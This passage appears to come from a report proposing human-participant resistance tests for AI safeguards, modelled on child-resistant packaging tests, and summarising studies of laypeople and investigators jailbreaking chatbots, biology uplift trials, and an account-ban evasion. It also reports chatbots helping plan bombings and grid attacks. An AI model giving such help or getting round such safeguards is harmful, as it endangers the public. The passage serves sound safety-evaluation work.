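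CPSC said it could not estimate how many poisonings the new test would prevent. It based its case on the surveys and the link between difficulty and misuse, not on a measured fall in poisonings after the change.

The Institute for Standards Research, part of the standards body ASTM, checked whether different testers would get the same result from the new adult test. It had four testing agencies each run four panels on the same two packages. One agency got noticeably higher success rates than the others on one of the packages, and nobody could say why. Every panel's success rate was still above 90%, so all four agencies would have passed both packages. For a package closer to the pass mark, the choice of agency might have decided whether it passed.

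### What happens to medicines at home

The child test starts with a closed package, but many poisonings don't. In one study, also cited by CPSC, of young children who had swallowed medicines, 17% of the medicines had come in child-resistant packaging but were no longer in a properly closed child-resistant package. Another 40% had never been in one. The law allows a manufacturer to sell one size of a non-prescription product in ordinary packaging, and a patient may ask for an ordinary cap on a prescription. Only the remaining 43% of cases could have involved a child opening a properly closed child-resistant package, as in the test.

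A second study, of about 2,000 cases, found a different split. Among the cases involving toxic drugs, someone had left a child-resistant cap off or loose in about 6% and had moved the medicine to another container in 17%. The medicine was in ordinary packaging in 18%. If these groups don't overlap, about 59% of the toxic-drug cases fall into none of them.

Dervišević and colleagues write that more than half of child poisonings still involve substances kept in compliant packaging. They give no clear primary source for this either, but the older studies make it believable. It would not mean that the packaging fails half the time. Suppose 90 of every 100 medicine bottles in homes are child-resistant and properly closed, and these account for 55% of poisonings, while the other ten account for 45%. An unprotected bottle would then be about seven times as likely to be involved in a poisoning as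 a protected one.

The children's ages also suggest that many of them probably found a loose cap, or tablets that somebody had already taken out, rather than opening a closed package. Worst Pills, Best Pills describes a 2017 study in which five US poison centres questioned 4,496 callers about young children who had got at tablets or other solid medicines without an adult knowing. In 72% of the cases the child was two or younger. The children on the test panel are older, and a package that keeps most of them out should be even harder for a two-year-old to open.

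Tests of the cap would also have missed problems with where people kept medicines and what pharmacists knew. In a 1986 survey of 2,015 poisonings from prescription drugs, CPSC's *Child Resistant Containers Save Childrens Lives* found that most of the medicine had been somewhere convenient for taking it, often a kitchen counter, table or cabinet. Some pharmacists also did not know that the law required a child-resistant cap unless someone asked for an ordinary one.

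Testers can check for wear, but the CDC still listed closures that stop working as designed among the causes of prescription-drug poisonings. Children at home may also get many more chances to open a package than the test's single ten-minute session allows. The test leaves out older children, and Dervišević and colleagues cite experiments in which some children aged five to eight opened child-resistant containers after watching an adult do it.

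Some products, such as laundry detergent packets, have weaker rules. The voluntary standard for these packets lets manufacturers choose among six ways to make the container child-resistant. Nationwide Children's (2024), a US children's hospital, reported that fewer young children had come into contact with the detergent since the standard was introduced, but that the drop was smaller than expected. Its researchers thought the choice of six methods was one likely reason, and suggested requiring packaging that meets the federal poison-prevention rules instead.

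Products can also change after a rule is in place. The Child Nicotine Poisoning Prevention Act of 2015 required child-resistant packaging for liquid nicotine, and earlier research had linked it to a fall in the number of young children exposed to e-cigarettes. *Pediatric Nicotine Exposures Reported to US Poison Centers* shows that the fall later reversed, and e-cigarette exposures among children under six rose by 243% over the study period. The reversal coincided with a move to disposable and cartridge-based devices. Many more children were inhaling nicotine, which suggests that they were switching on the devices themselves, and child-resistant caps on bottles of liquid don't prevent that.

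## Choosing which users to test with

For medicine bottles, the law largely settles who should take part in a test, because it protects children under five. No law names an equivalent group for AI, and no standards body appears to have published rules for choosing one. A tester could adapt the packaging rules to AI in four steps:

1. Name the harm that the safeguard should prevent.
2. Find out who causes or suffers that harm in practice.
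3. Describe those people by traits a recruiter can check, such as age, training and how often they use AI.
4. Set quotas for these traits and decide whom to exclude.

Choosing a panel starts with identifying the harm, because one product may need different panels for different harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 case in which pupils at a Spanish school used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates. The girls never used the app, so a test for this harm needs the kind of pupil who might make the images. When the harm is a chatbot encouraging someone to hurt themselves, however, the user is the person at risk.

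### Three kinds of skill

People who write about AI misuse often call an untrained person a novice, but they mean different things by it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects the descriptions of dangerous users in AI developers' safety policies. OpenAI's policy defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". G42, an Emirati AI company, refers to an "individual with only introductory biology experience". Neither phrase specifies how good the person is with chatbots or how long they will keep trying.

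A safeguard might stop some chemistry novices much more often than others. Take three invented people who know only the chemistry they learned at school. A retired accountant uses a chatbot for recipes and gives up at the first refusal, so a safeguard might stop the accountant every time. A student has spent months swapping jailbreaks online, and the same safeguard might hardly ever work. A man with a grudge is clumsy with chatbots but will try every evening for a month, so whether the safeguard stops him depends on how well it holds up over that time.

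A recruiter therefore needs at least three separate scales:

| Scale | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the hazardous subject | Nothing beyond school | Some university courses or a related job | A degree in the subject or laboratory experience |
| Skill with AI systems | Uses a chatbot less than once a month | Uses one every week and rewords questions that go badly | Has defeated safeguards on purpose, or builds software with AI models |
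| Persistence | Stops at the first refusal | Tries for a few minutes | Keeps going for a whole session and comes back later |

These levels are only a suggestion, and nobody has tested how well they predict who gets past a safeguard. Persistence is the hardest to check because it depends on how much a person wants the answer. A recruiter could time how long people stick with a dull puzzle, but a teenager who drops the puzzle after two minutes might spend half an hour asking about fireworks.

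The scales also help separate ordinary users from expert attackers. The student who swaps jailbreaks is at the top of the scale for AI skill, so he belongs in an expert test even though he knows no chemistry.

### How misuse assessments describe people

Zhang's paper, a master's project at Tsinghua University, covers the safety policies that 12 AI developers had published by April 2026. At least three don't describe a dangerous user at all. Others use labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" without defining them. Magic, an AI coding company, is unusually specific about one attacker, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power.

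To replace these labels, Zhang proposes describing each person or group by six attributes, each with four or five tiers:

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into existing products | Makes breakthroughs in what AI can do |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has mastered the subject |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a very small cluster | An institution of 100 or more |
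| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

A full profile gives a tier for every attribute. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology who works alone, can use a university laboratory, has very little money, and has been planning for months. This person already has most of the knowledge, so Zhang suggests recruiting participants with real expertise and testing whether AI helps with planning. Another is a group of five criminals who are good with AI but know little about their target. For them, Zhang suggests testing over several sessions how well the model fills gaps in their knowledge.

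Zhang wants developers to publish these profiles before they run a test, as medical researchers register the plan of a trial. Like the fixed age bands in packaging tests, this would prevent a developer from choosing a more favorable panel after seeing the results.

The taxonomy is less useful for ordinary users. It covers only cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it doesn't classify people by age or state of mind. Its lowest tiers are also very broad. The lowest tier of technical sophistication includes anyone who works only through prompts, so the accountant and the student are both in it. The tiers can be hard to apply, too. Zhang describes the radicalised researcher as having little experience of AI beyond consumer products, but places this person in the second tier, which is for people who run their own models.

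### Who misuses AI in practice

The most detailed evidence on who misuses AI comes from AI companies, which publish reports on accounts they have banned. Of the eight case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), four are about covert influence operations and three are about scams. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors and politically motivated individuals.

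The companies pick cases for these reports because they are interesting, not because they are common, so a tester who chose a panel from them would recruit almost no ordinary users. Anthropic warns that its examples "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found. In an earlier report, Anthropic (2025), its threat team also concentrated on "sophisticated" cases. These investigators would have little interest in somebody who asks how to poison a neighbour, gets a refusal and logs off. The reports also leave out anyone the companies failed to notice.

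Anthropic observes that people who openly state a harmful aim are often not very sophisticated. In one Iranian hacking operation, its model Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user obscured the purpose. A test panel of people who only ask bluntly would therefore make a product look safer than it is.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger group, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gives each account a risk score based on the user's profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible damage. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation. According to the technology news site ITPro, the least skilled users used about 16 different attack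 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

This is weak evidence that skill hardly matters any more, because the accounts are a poor sample for judging that. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough recorded activity to classify, so everyone in the data had already got fairly far. If safeguards stopped most unskilled people at the start, the few who remained would look much like the experts. The score also measures how worrying a case is, not how hard the person found it to get past a safeguard.

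Lone attackers are closer to the unskilled person who means harm, but their subject knowledge can vary widely. *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026) discusses five attacks from 2025 and early 2026 in which the attacker had used a chatbot. Two of the attackers were 16. One of them, in Finland, used ChatGPT during six months of preparation before stabbing three classmates. Another attacker was a decorated US Special Forces soldier, who presumably knew far more about weapons than most people.

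These people can also be very persistent. OpenAI banned the account of the suspect in the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada about eight months before the attack (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). She got around the ban with a second account, which OpenAI found only after police named her (paNOW, *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*, 2026). In the older terrorism data that Zhang uses to set the time tiers, 272 cases had usable dates. Only about 5% of the attackers in those cases planned for less than a day, and four in five planned for more than ten days, so a one-hour session can't reproduce this persistence.

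We know about these cases because somebody carried out an attack or the police made an arrest. People who gave up after a refusal leave no public record, so the cases can't show what share of would-be attackers a safeguard stops. They also don't show that the chatbot changed what happened. A threat assessment specialist quoted by Mother Jones (2026) cautions that individual cases don't necessarily prove the technology alone can cause violence. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) reports a "notable rise" in such cases, but part of that rise may come from police checking chat histories more often. Varga also has a commercial interest, since his company developed software that monitors chatbot conversations.

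Some investigators have tried to fill the gap by acting as ordinary users. Meyer (2026) reports in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that federal investigators did this with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and that all four helped plan a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. This is a serious result, but investigators have a professional reason to keep trying, so it doesn't show how many members of the public would get past the safeguards.

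### What incidents involving children add

Jiao and colleagues looked at a different kind of evidence, 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or could have done. They took the incidents from three public databases and gave each one a main cause:

| Main cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people or organisations deployed, designed or governed the system | 779 | 59% |
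| Misuse or abuse | 297 | 22% |
| Faulty behaviour by the model | 196 | 15% |
| Poor handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

In most of these incidents, then, the main problem was not a user trying to do harm. In one example from the largest group, Snapchat's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. A panel of people trying to defeat safeguards could miss this kind of failure, because a teenager may run into it just by chatting normally.

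Different harms also call for different panels. Sexualised images and sexual exploitation made up 447 incidents, about a third of the total. Many people on a panel for these harms would be those who make the images. Another 409 incidents involved psychological harm, such as compulsive use and self-harm, where the child is more likely to be the user. Jiao and colleagues did not record whether the harmed child had used the system, so the exact split is unknown from their data.

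The counts cover only reported incidents, so they don't show which harms are most common. Journalists and courts notice a fake nude image more readily than a child who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot. The databases rely mainly on English-language sources, and none of the incidents includes a child's own account. The two people who coded the causes agreed only moderately before they settled their differences, so the shares in the table are provisional. Some incidents involve robots or school weapon detectors, and a chatbot test would be irrelevant to those.

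The choice of database also makes a large difference. Jiao and colleagues took 1,143 of their incidents from the OECD's incident monitor. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, searched the other two databases and found only 90 relevant incidents. She also notes that reported incidents tend to be extreme.

### Four possible panels

The evidence supports testing with more than one kind of user. The rules below are examples a recruiter could use, and none comes from an existing AI standard.

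| Panel | Include | Exclude | Can testers recruit them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers testing limits | Ages 13 to 17, at least half aged 16 or 17; use a chatbot every week | Anyone who collects or shares jailbreaks; anyone in a mental health crisis | Yes, for mild requests, if both the teenager and a parent agree |
| Adults with ill intent and no training | Adults with no training in the subject; use a chatbot every week; high persistence | Security professionals; experienced jailbreakers; anyone who wants to cause real harm | Only stand-ins without ill intent, who pursue a harmless goal |
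| People in distress | Adults who have recovered from a past crisis and have a clinician's approval | Anyone now in crisis | Not for a resistance test, but they can help judge conversations |
| Careless users of AI agents | Adults who already let an agent use their email, files or payments | Anyone with security training | Yes, with dummy accounts |

Teenagers are the easiest of these groups to compare with the children in a packaging test. They could try to get a chatbot to write an insulting poem about an invented teacher or discuss a topic it should discuss only with adults. They should not try to get help with an attack, so adults have to run that test in their place. Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN did this by posing as 13-year-old boys. According to Taipei Times (2026), eight of the ten chatbots they tested gave help in more than half of their responses.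 As in the Center's ChatGPT test, the adults were guessing what a teenager would type.

Testers can't recruit people who intend harm, but they can recruit stand-ins with similar subject knowledge and skill with AI. The stand-ins can try to get a harmless piece of information that the developer has told the system to protect. They will probably give up sooner than someone with a grudge, because they care less about the answer. A low failure rate in this panel is therefore weaker evidence that the safeguard works than a high rate is that it doesn't.

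Testing with people in distress could harm them. Asking a suicidal person to find out whether a chatbot will discuss suicide methods would be indefensible. A single session would also miss much of the danger. Jiao and colleagues include the case of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after several months of conversation with a chatbot character. They point out that no single message needs to cross a safety line in such a case.

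Clinicians and people who have recovered from a crisis can instead read conversations and judge whether the replies would have been safe for someone in crisis. Kempermann and colleagues recommend a similar method, in which evaluators judge each answer against profiles of different users. This method measures the share of replies or conversations that are unsafe, not a failure rate per user.

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as sending emails or changing files. Careless users aren't trying to get past the safeguards, so the tester gives them everyday jobs to do with an agent and counts how many end in harm, such as the agent deleting the wrong files or sending private data to a stranger. Guru and colleagues imagine a more serious accident, in which an inexperienced user experiments with a coding agent and ends up with working attack software. Misuse reports don't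 reliably show how often such accidents happen, because they focus on people who mean harm.

### Choosing the people most likely to succeed

The child panel for packaging is weighted towards the children most able to open a package, and people testing AI safeguards can weight each of their panels the same way. If a safeguard is meant to stop untrained adults, the panel should be weighted towards untrained adults who use chatbots often and don't give up easily.

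Without quotas, a developer could lower the measured failure rate by recruiting different users. Suppose 5% of occasional users and 20% of frequent users get past a safeguard. If 10% of the panel were frequent users, the failure rate would be $0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 6.5\%$. If 80% were frequent users, the same safeguard would have a failure rate of $0.2 \times 5\% + 0.8 \times 20\% = 17\%$.

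Age is a simple guide for packaging tests because the older children in the panel open more packages. Nobody has shown which traits predict success as well against AI safeguards. A 17-year-old may be no better than a 14-year-old at getting past a refusal, and frequent users may be more used to accepting refusals. Testers should therefore run a small pilot with several groups, then weight the main panel towards the group that gets past the safeguards most often.

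The equivalent for careless users of agents is to test with the people most likely to come to harm, probably those who approve every request without reading it.

A panel weighted in this way gives a cautious assessment of the product, but it overstates how often typical users succeed. Multiplying the panel's success rate by the number of people who use a chatbot would overestimate how many of them would succeed. An accurate estimate requires either a representative panel or separate results for each group, reweighted to match the public.

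### Screening out people who could not do the task anyway

Packaging testers replace adults who can't open even an ordinary bottle. The resistance half of an AI test needs a similar rule, because a participant who can't ask a chatbot a clear question won't get anything harmful from it even if it has no safeguards. Counting that person makes the product look safer than it is.

To fix this, the tester gives everyone who failed to get past the safeguard a harmless task of similar difficulty, which the system will not refuse. For example, if the protected information was a set of multi-step instructions, the harmless task could be to get full instructions for building a birdhouse. The tester replaces people who can't do the harmless task and keeps everyone else.

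Suppose 20 of 200 participants get past a safeguard, a failure rate of 10%. Of the other 180, 40 can't do the harmless task either. Excluding those 40 raises the rate to 20 out of 160, or 12.5%, and it should stay near that level after 40 new people replace them.

The harmless task should come after the main test, as the ordinary bottles do in a packaging test. It must measure whether people can use a chatbot, not how persistent they are. Someone who can use a chatbot but gives up after two refusals should stay in the panel, because the safeguard has worked on that person. CPSC likewise kept adults who gave up on a package early.

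### Disabled people and speakers of other languages

Packaging tests leave out children whose disability would interfere with the test. Copying this rule in AI tests would exclude people for no good reason. Somebody who can't use a keyboard may dictate to a chatbot every day, but would fail a screening task that required typing. A product's voice mode may also have different safeguards from its text box, and a panel without people who rely on voice might never try the voice mode. Testers should let participants use the equipment they use at home for both the screening task and the main test.

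Language raises a similar problem. A screening task in English would exclude people who are able to use a chatbot in Arabic or Vietnamese, so testers couldn't find out whether the safeguard works in those languages. Published cases won't make up for this, because so many come from English-language reports.

A developer that sells its product in several languages should test a full panel of users in each one, or limit its safety claim to the languages it has tested. If it only adds a few speakers of other languages to the main panel, a serious weakness in one language may not show in the average. Suppose 9 of 180 people who use a chatbot in English get past its safeguards, and so do 10 of 20 who use it in another language. The overall failure rate is 9.5%, but the rate is 5% in English and 50% in the other language. Twenty people are also too few to estimate the second rate precisely.

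## Running a test with human participants

Once testers have a panel, they must decide what to ask people to do, how long to give them, and what counts as getting past the safeguard. No AI standard appears to settle these questions. A few studies have asked laypeople to get past safeguards, or had novices use a chatbot on a hazardous subject, and their results can help testers design a session.

### Laypeople who tried to get past safeguards

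*Don't Listen To Me* is the study most like a resistance test. Its 92 participants tried to make GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, write a believable fake news story. Half of them rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at five or less out of ten, and the researchers classed them as novices. Participants could try as often as they liked and stop at any time, but they couldn't talk to one another. The researchers explained beforehand what a jailbreak is but didn't show any examples.

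Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking directly for the story, and all of those requests failed. Many then made small changes to the request, and those attempts failed too. A test that stopped after one request would have made the safeguard look very strong against novices, but some of them later got detailed stories by trying their own ideas. Only 11 of the 46 self-rated experts tried asking directly. Half of the participants could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, which made no statistically significant difference.

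Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, asked 20 people in South Korea, all graduates of less prestigious universities, to get chatbots to produce biased replies about such graduates. The participants drew on their own experience of discrimination to find these biases, so a panel chosen only for general traits such as age might have missed some. The study covers only subtle prejudice, which is probably much harder for a safeguard to recognise than a request for a weapon.

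### Two trials with novices in biology

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of how much AI helps people who know little biology. Researchers at Scale AI, a data company, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of tasks. Ten participants were classed as non-STEM (from outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics), though two of them had studied computing. These ten alternated between using AI and using only the ordinary web. The other 47 had STEM backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one coding task under one of these conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

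Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. This appears to be an odds ratio, because accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.5. Novices with AI also beat experts, who had only the web, on three of the four task sets that experts tried. The models dated from 2025, and newer ones are more capable.

The study's main finding about safeguards is that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. This figure is too indirect to support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use in biology.

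After each task, participants wrote at least a paragraph about how it had gone. An AI model read what they wrote and marked any text in which the person reported struggling with refusals or filters. It marked text from 10.4% of participants, and the 89.6% is everyone else. The suggested questions were about when people had felt stuck and when the chatbot had been unhelpful or frustrating. None were about refusals, so someone who got two refusals, reworded the question and then got an answer might not have mentioned it.

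The percentages for this group also all fit a total of 77, although only 57 people took part, so the researchers may have counted some people more than once. Another label, "LLM refusal", sounds like a better measure, but the codebook doesn't define it. It applies to 24.7% of the group with AI and also to 22.1% of the group without AI, who had no chatbot to refuse them.

Even a precise refusal rate from this study would be a poor guide to the rate for ordinary users. Some participants had experience in prompt engineering or evaluating models, and the paper says they included "expert red teamers". Anyone who got a refusal could switch to another model. Many of the questions were about laboratory methods that safeguards might be designed to allow. Still, when the researchers gave the longest virology task to four models without a human user, two refused most or all of the prompts. The study's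 software logged almost every query, so researchers could count refusals directly in a future test.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of practical laboratory work run by Active Site, a research organisation. Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the web, and 76 to use the web alone. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA.

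The main outcome was completing the three middle tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the web group managed. The groups did not differ significantly on any single task, although 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the web group. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

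Giving people a chatbot doesn't guarantee that they will use it much. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. The average participant sent 23 prompts a day, but heavier users were not clearly better at growing cells. The trial doesn't test safeguards, because its models had their safety classifiers switched off. In a resistance test, however, a participant who barely tries looks the same as one whom the safeguard stopped, so testers should report how many attempts each person made.

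### What happens in a session

No published source appears to describe a complete resistance test for AI. Except for those that cite a study, the steps below apply the packaging rules to AI.

Every participant gets the same written request, such as "Please try to get the chatbot to give you the full recipe for this dye." As in the packaging test, the tester doesn't call the task a game or a race. The tester also avoids the word "jailbreak", because participants would learn from it that there are ways past the safeguard.

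Participants may hold back if they think they could lose their own accounts, so the tester gives them test accounts and tells them they may type anything. The developer agrees to this in advance, but the staff who watch for abuse shouldn't know which accounts belong to the test. If they ban an account before its user gets anything harmful, the session ends and the safeguard has worked.

A session could last an hour, split in half like the packaging test. Nobody has shown that an hour is the right length, and Kim's sessions took two to two and a half hours. Testers could run a longer pilot to see when people stop succeeding. If somebody gives up early, the tester notes the time and encourages them to continue. A person who still wants to stop counts as part of the panel, as a child would in the packaging test.

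*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, warns that incentives can dramatically affect how participants perform. Packaging testers offer children no reward, and the closest equivalent for adults is a flat fee. A bonus for success could make adults who stand in for malicious users try longer, but it should be the same for every product.

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tried another way to give participants a motive. They asked non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and gave each person a character to play, with a life history and reasons for the attack. Playing a character may help people think like an attacker, but it probably won't make them try every evening for a month.

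Participants shouldn't search the web in the first half of the session. Someone who finds a bypass online has in effect seen the demonstration early, so the two halves would measure much the same thing. Search engines also give AI-written answers, so a participant could get help from a different AI without meaning to. Hong and colleagues let people read online forums but not post, and blocked email and messaging. The same rules would be reasonable for the second half.

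Adults should work alone, because if one person finds a way past the safeguard and tells the others, ten successes may come from a single idea. Teenagers often share tricks, so testers could seat them in pairs, give each teenager a chatbot, and let them talk as children do in the packaging test.

### Harmless stand-ins for dangerous content

Testers can't give members of the public real instructions for a weapon. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends using substitute tasks and checking how closely they resemble the real ones. Hong and colleagues used substitute tasks. Together, these resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus was harmless and the tasks didn't form a single working procedure.

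To test a chatbot, the developer could invent a dye, give the model access to a ten-step recipe for it, and set the safeguards to protect the recipe as if it were for a poison. Participants couldn't hurt anyone with the recipe or find it elsewhere. However, models learn during training to refuse questions about poisons, and a newly added rule about a dye may be much easier to get around.

Testers can check for this by running the same known bypasses against the dye and the real subject. A program can run them, so no participant sees the replies. Suppose they try 50 bypasses. If six work on both, 42 on neither and two on only one, the dye is a fair substitute. If 20 work on the dye and only six on the real subject, the dye is too easy and the test will overstate the failure rate.

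Tests of milder harms may not need a substitute. An adult can ask for a fake news story, as in *Don't Listen To Me*, as long as nobody publishes it.

### Giving participants a known bypass

After 30 minutes, the tester demonstrates a bypass already in circulation to everyone who hasn't yet succeeded. This is realistic because people share bypasses widely. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites research that found 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. *Don't Listen To Me* identified four existing prompts that worked more than half the time on average across three models of that period.

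The tester should choose the bypass by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the one most widely shared in the previous month. Otherwise a developer could pick one that it has already blocked. The tester shows the bypass working once, on a different harmless request, and doesn't explain why it works. If the bypass fails on the product, the tester uses an older model for the demonstration. Participants then have another 30 minutes to try the bypass on their own request.

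More people will have succeeded by the end of the hour than by the halfway point, partly because they have seen the bypass and partly because they have had twice as long. Packaging tests don't separate the two effects. An AI test could do so by giving the demonstration to a random half of the panel while the other half carries on without it. Gupta and colleagues faced a similar problem. One of their groups planned an attack without AI and revised the plan with AI the next day, while another had AI from the start. Comparing the groups let them measure how much AI helped with making a new plan separately from how much it helped with improving an existing one.

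Here are invented results for two chatbots, each tested with 200 people:

| | Chatbot C | Chatbot D |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded in the first 30 minutes | 4% | 4% |
| Succeeded within the hour, no demonstration | 7% | 7% |
| Succeeded within the hour, with demonstration | 9% | 41% |

The first half of the test can't distinguish chatbots C and D. Extra time adds three percentage points to both failure rates, but the demonstration adds another two points for chatbot C and 34 for chatbot D. Chatbot D's safeguard works mainly because most people don't know the bypass, so its failure rate could rise sharply if a popular video explained it.

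A small gap is harder to interpret, because the product may resist the bypass or participants may not have understood how to use it. To find out, testers can have the participants who failed try the same bypass on the older model, where it is known to work. A small gap also doesn't show whether the product will resist bypasses invented later, so testers will need to repeat the second half of the test from time to time.

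### How much harmful information counts

In a blister pack test, a child counts as a failure only after getting into enough units. AI tests need a similar rule, because a chatbot may stop refusing and still give an answer too vague or inaccurate to help anyone. *Speak Easy* (2025) scores jailbroken answers by how actionable and informative they are, not just by whether the model complied.

Before the test, subject experts should decide how much information makes a harmful dose. For the ten-step dye recipe, they might require at least seven correct steps, including the two most difficult. A participant who gets all ten steps, but with five of them wrong, hasn't received a harmful dose. Correct steps add up over a session, as tablets do, so a participant who gets three from one reply and four from another may have received one. For some harms, such as sexual images of a real person, a single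 item is enough.

Judges should score everything the chatbot wrote, not just what the participant noticed or copied down, because a participant may overlook a correct step that a more determined person would use. Packaging testers similarly count every tablet within a child's reach.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible but wrong answer may stop people better than a refusal, because a refusal prompts them to look elsewhere. The dose rule would count such an answer as a success for the safeguard. But it could also mislead someone with a legitimate question, and the resistance test wouldn't detect that.

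A dose set by experts is still only an estimate, because, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* notes, a score doesn't show whether a reply could help someone cause harm. Hong and colleagues' results show how wide the gap between scores and real help can be. Most of their participants didn't finish the main tasks, even with the leading models of the time.

### Who judges the results

At least two people should judge each transcript separately, without knowing which product it came from or whether the participant saw the demonstration. In Gupta and colleagues' study, subject experts who didn't know which plans had involved AI scored each stage for accuracy and completeness, and estimated its chance of success. In Hong's trial, two couriers who had no part in the scoring collected the samples, and the researchers mixed the groups' samples before assessing them.

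A larger group of judges can vote. *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026) used five people and counted a jailbreak as successful if at least three said it was. The human judges gave slightly lower success rates than AI judges did, which the researchers attributed to people being stricter.

Testers should also check how well the judges agree, but the percentage of agreement can be misleading when failures are rare. Suppose two judges read 200 transcripts. Both find a harmful dose in 16, both find none in 172, and they disagree about 12. They agree on 94% of the transcripts, but most of that agreement comes from easy cases in which the chatbot refused everything. The failure rate is 14% if either judge's finding is enough to count as a failure, but 8% if both must agree.

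Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If each judge finds a harmful dose in 22 transcripts, or 11%, then $p_e = 0.11^2 + 0.89^2$, or about 0.80. Kappa is then about 0.69, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A third judge should settle the 12 disputed cases. If a test produces many disputes, the experts probably need to define a harmful dose more clearly.

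Some researchers doubt that this kind of scoring is worthwhile. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies, which measure how much better people do with AI, should describe in detail how people use it instead of testing a hypothesis. The researchers reached this view after piloting their protocol with volunteers, and point out that nobody currently needs a "go/no-go" answer from such studies. A test modelled on packaging tests has to give one, because a product must pass or fail. Testers can still keep the transcripts, which may show the developer why people got past the safeguards.

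### Consent, distress and harmful output

An independent ethics board should approve the test before it starts, as boards did for *Don't Listen To Me* and for Hong and colleagues. The consent form should explain that the tester will record everything participants type and that some replies may be offensive or disturbing. Participants should be able to leave at any time and keep their pay for the time they have spent. It also helps to tell them, as CPSC's form does, that the test is of the product, not of them. Kim and colleagues cite research in which people testing AI felt that they themselves were being evaluated.

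Kim and colleagues took particular care to limit distress. Their advertisement warned that the study might involve offensive content. They screened applicants for symptoms of trauma, turned away seven people, and gave them information about counselling. They measured participants' mood and self-esteem before and after the session. Participants experienced stress and had negative thoughts about their own group, but also gained a sense of agency from helping to make AI safer. Trying to get a dye recipe would probably be much less upsetting, but tests of self-harm or harassment safeguards would need similar precautions.

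These studies offer little guidance on testing with minors. Hong and colleagues accepted only adults, and the youngest age group in *Don't Listen To Me* was 18 to 25. Teenagers shouldn't see the demonstration, even with mild requests, because they could use the bypass at home. Adults would have to take their place in the second half. A teenager may also type something that suggests they are in danger, so the tester should decide whom to tell in that case and explain this to the teenager and the parents before they agree to take part.

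Adults could take the bypass home too. To prevent this, the test software could insert the bypass text at the press of a button without showing it, but participants would then be less able to adapt it. Packaging testers end by warning children not to open such packages alone, and AI testers could end by explaining why the safeguard exists.

Judges may have to read far more of the harmful material than any participant does. A program can sort the transcripts first, so that judges read only the possible failures and a random sample of the rest to check for failures the program missed. Testers should limit how long judges work at a stretch, restrict access to the transcripts, and delete dangerous material once the scores are final.

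A participant may also discover a new way to bypass the safeguard. The tester should report it privately to the developer and publish the failure rate without the method. If the results themselves are sensitive, an outside panel can decide what to release. Hong and colleagues' advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks of publishing their trial and authorised its release.

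## Using written prompts, simulated users and automated search instead of people

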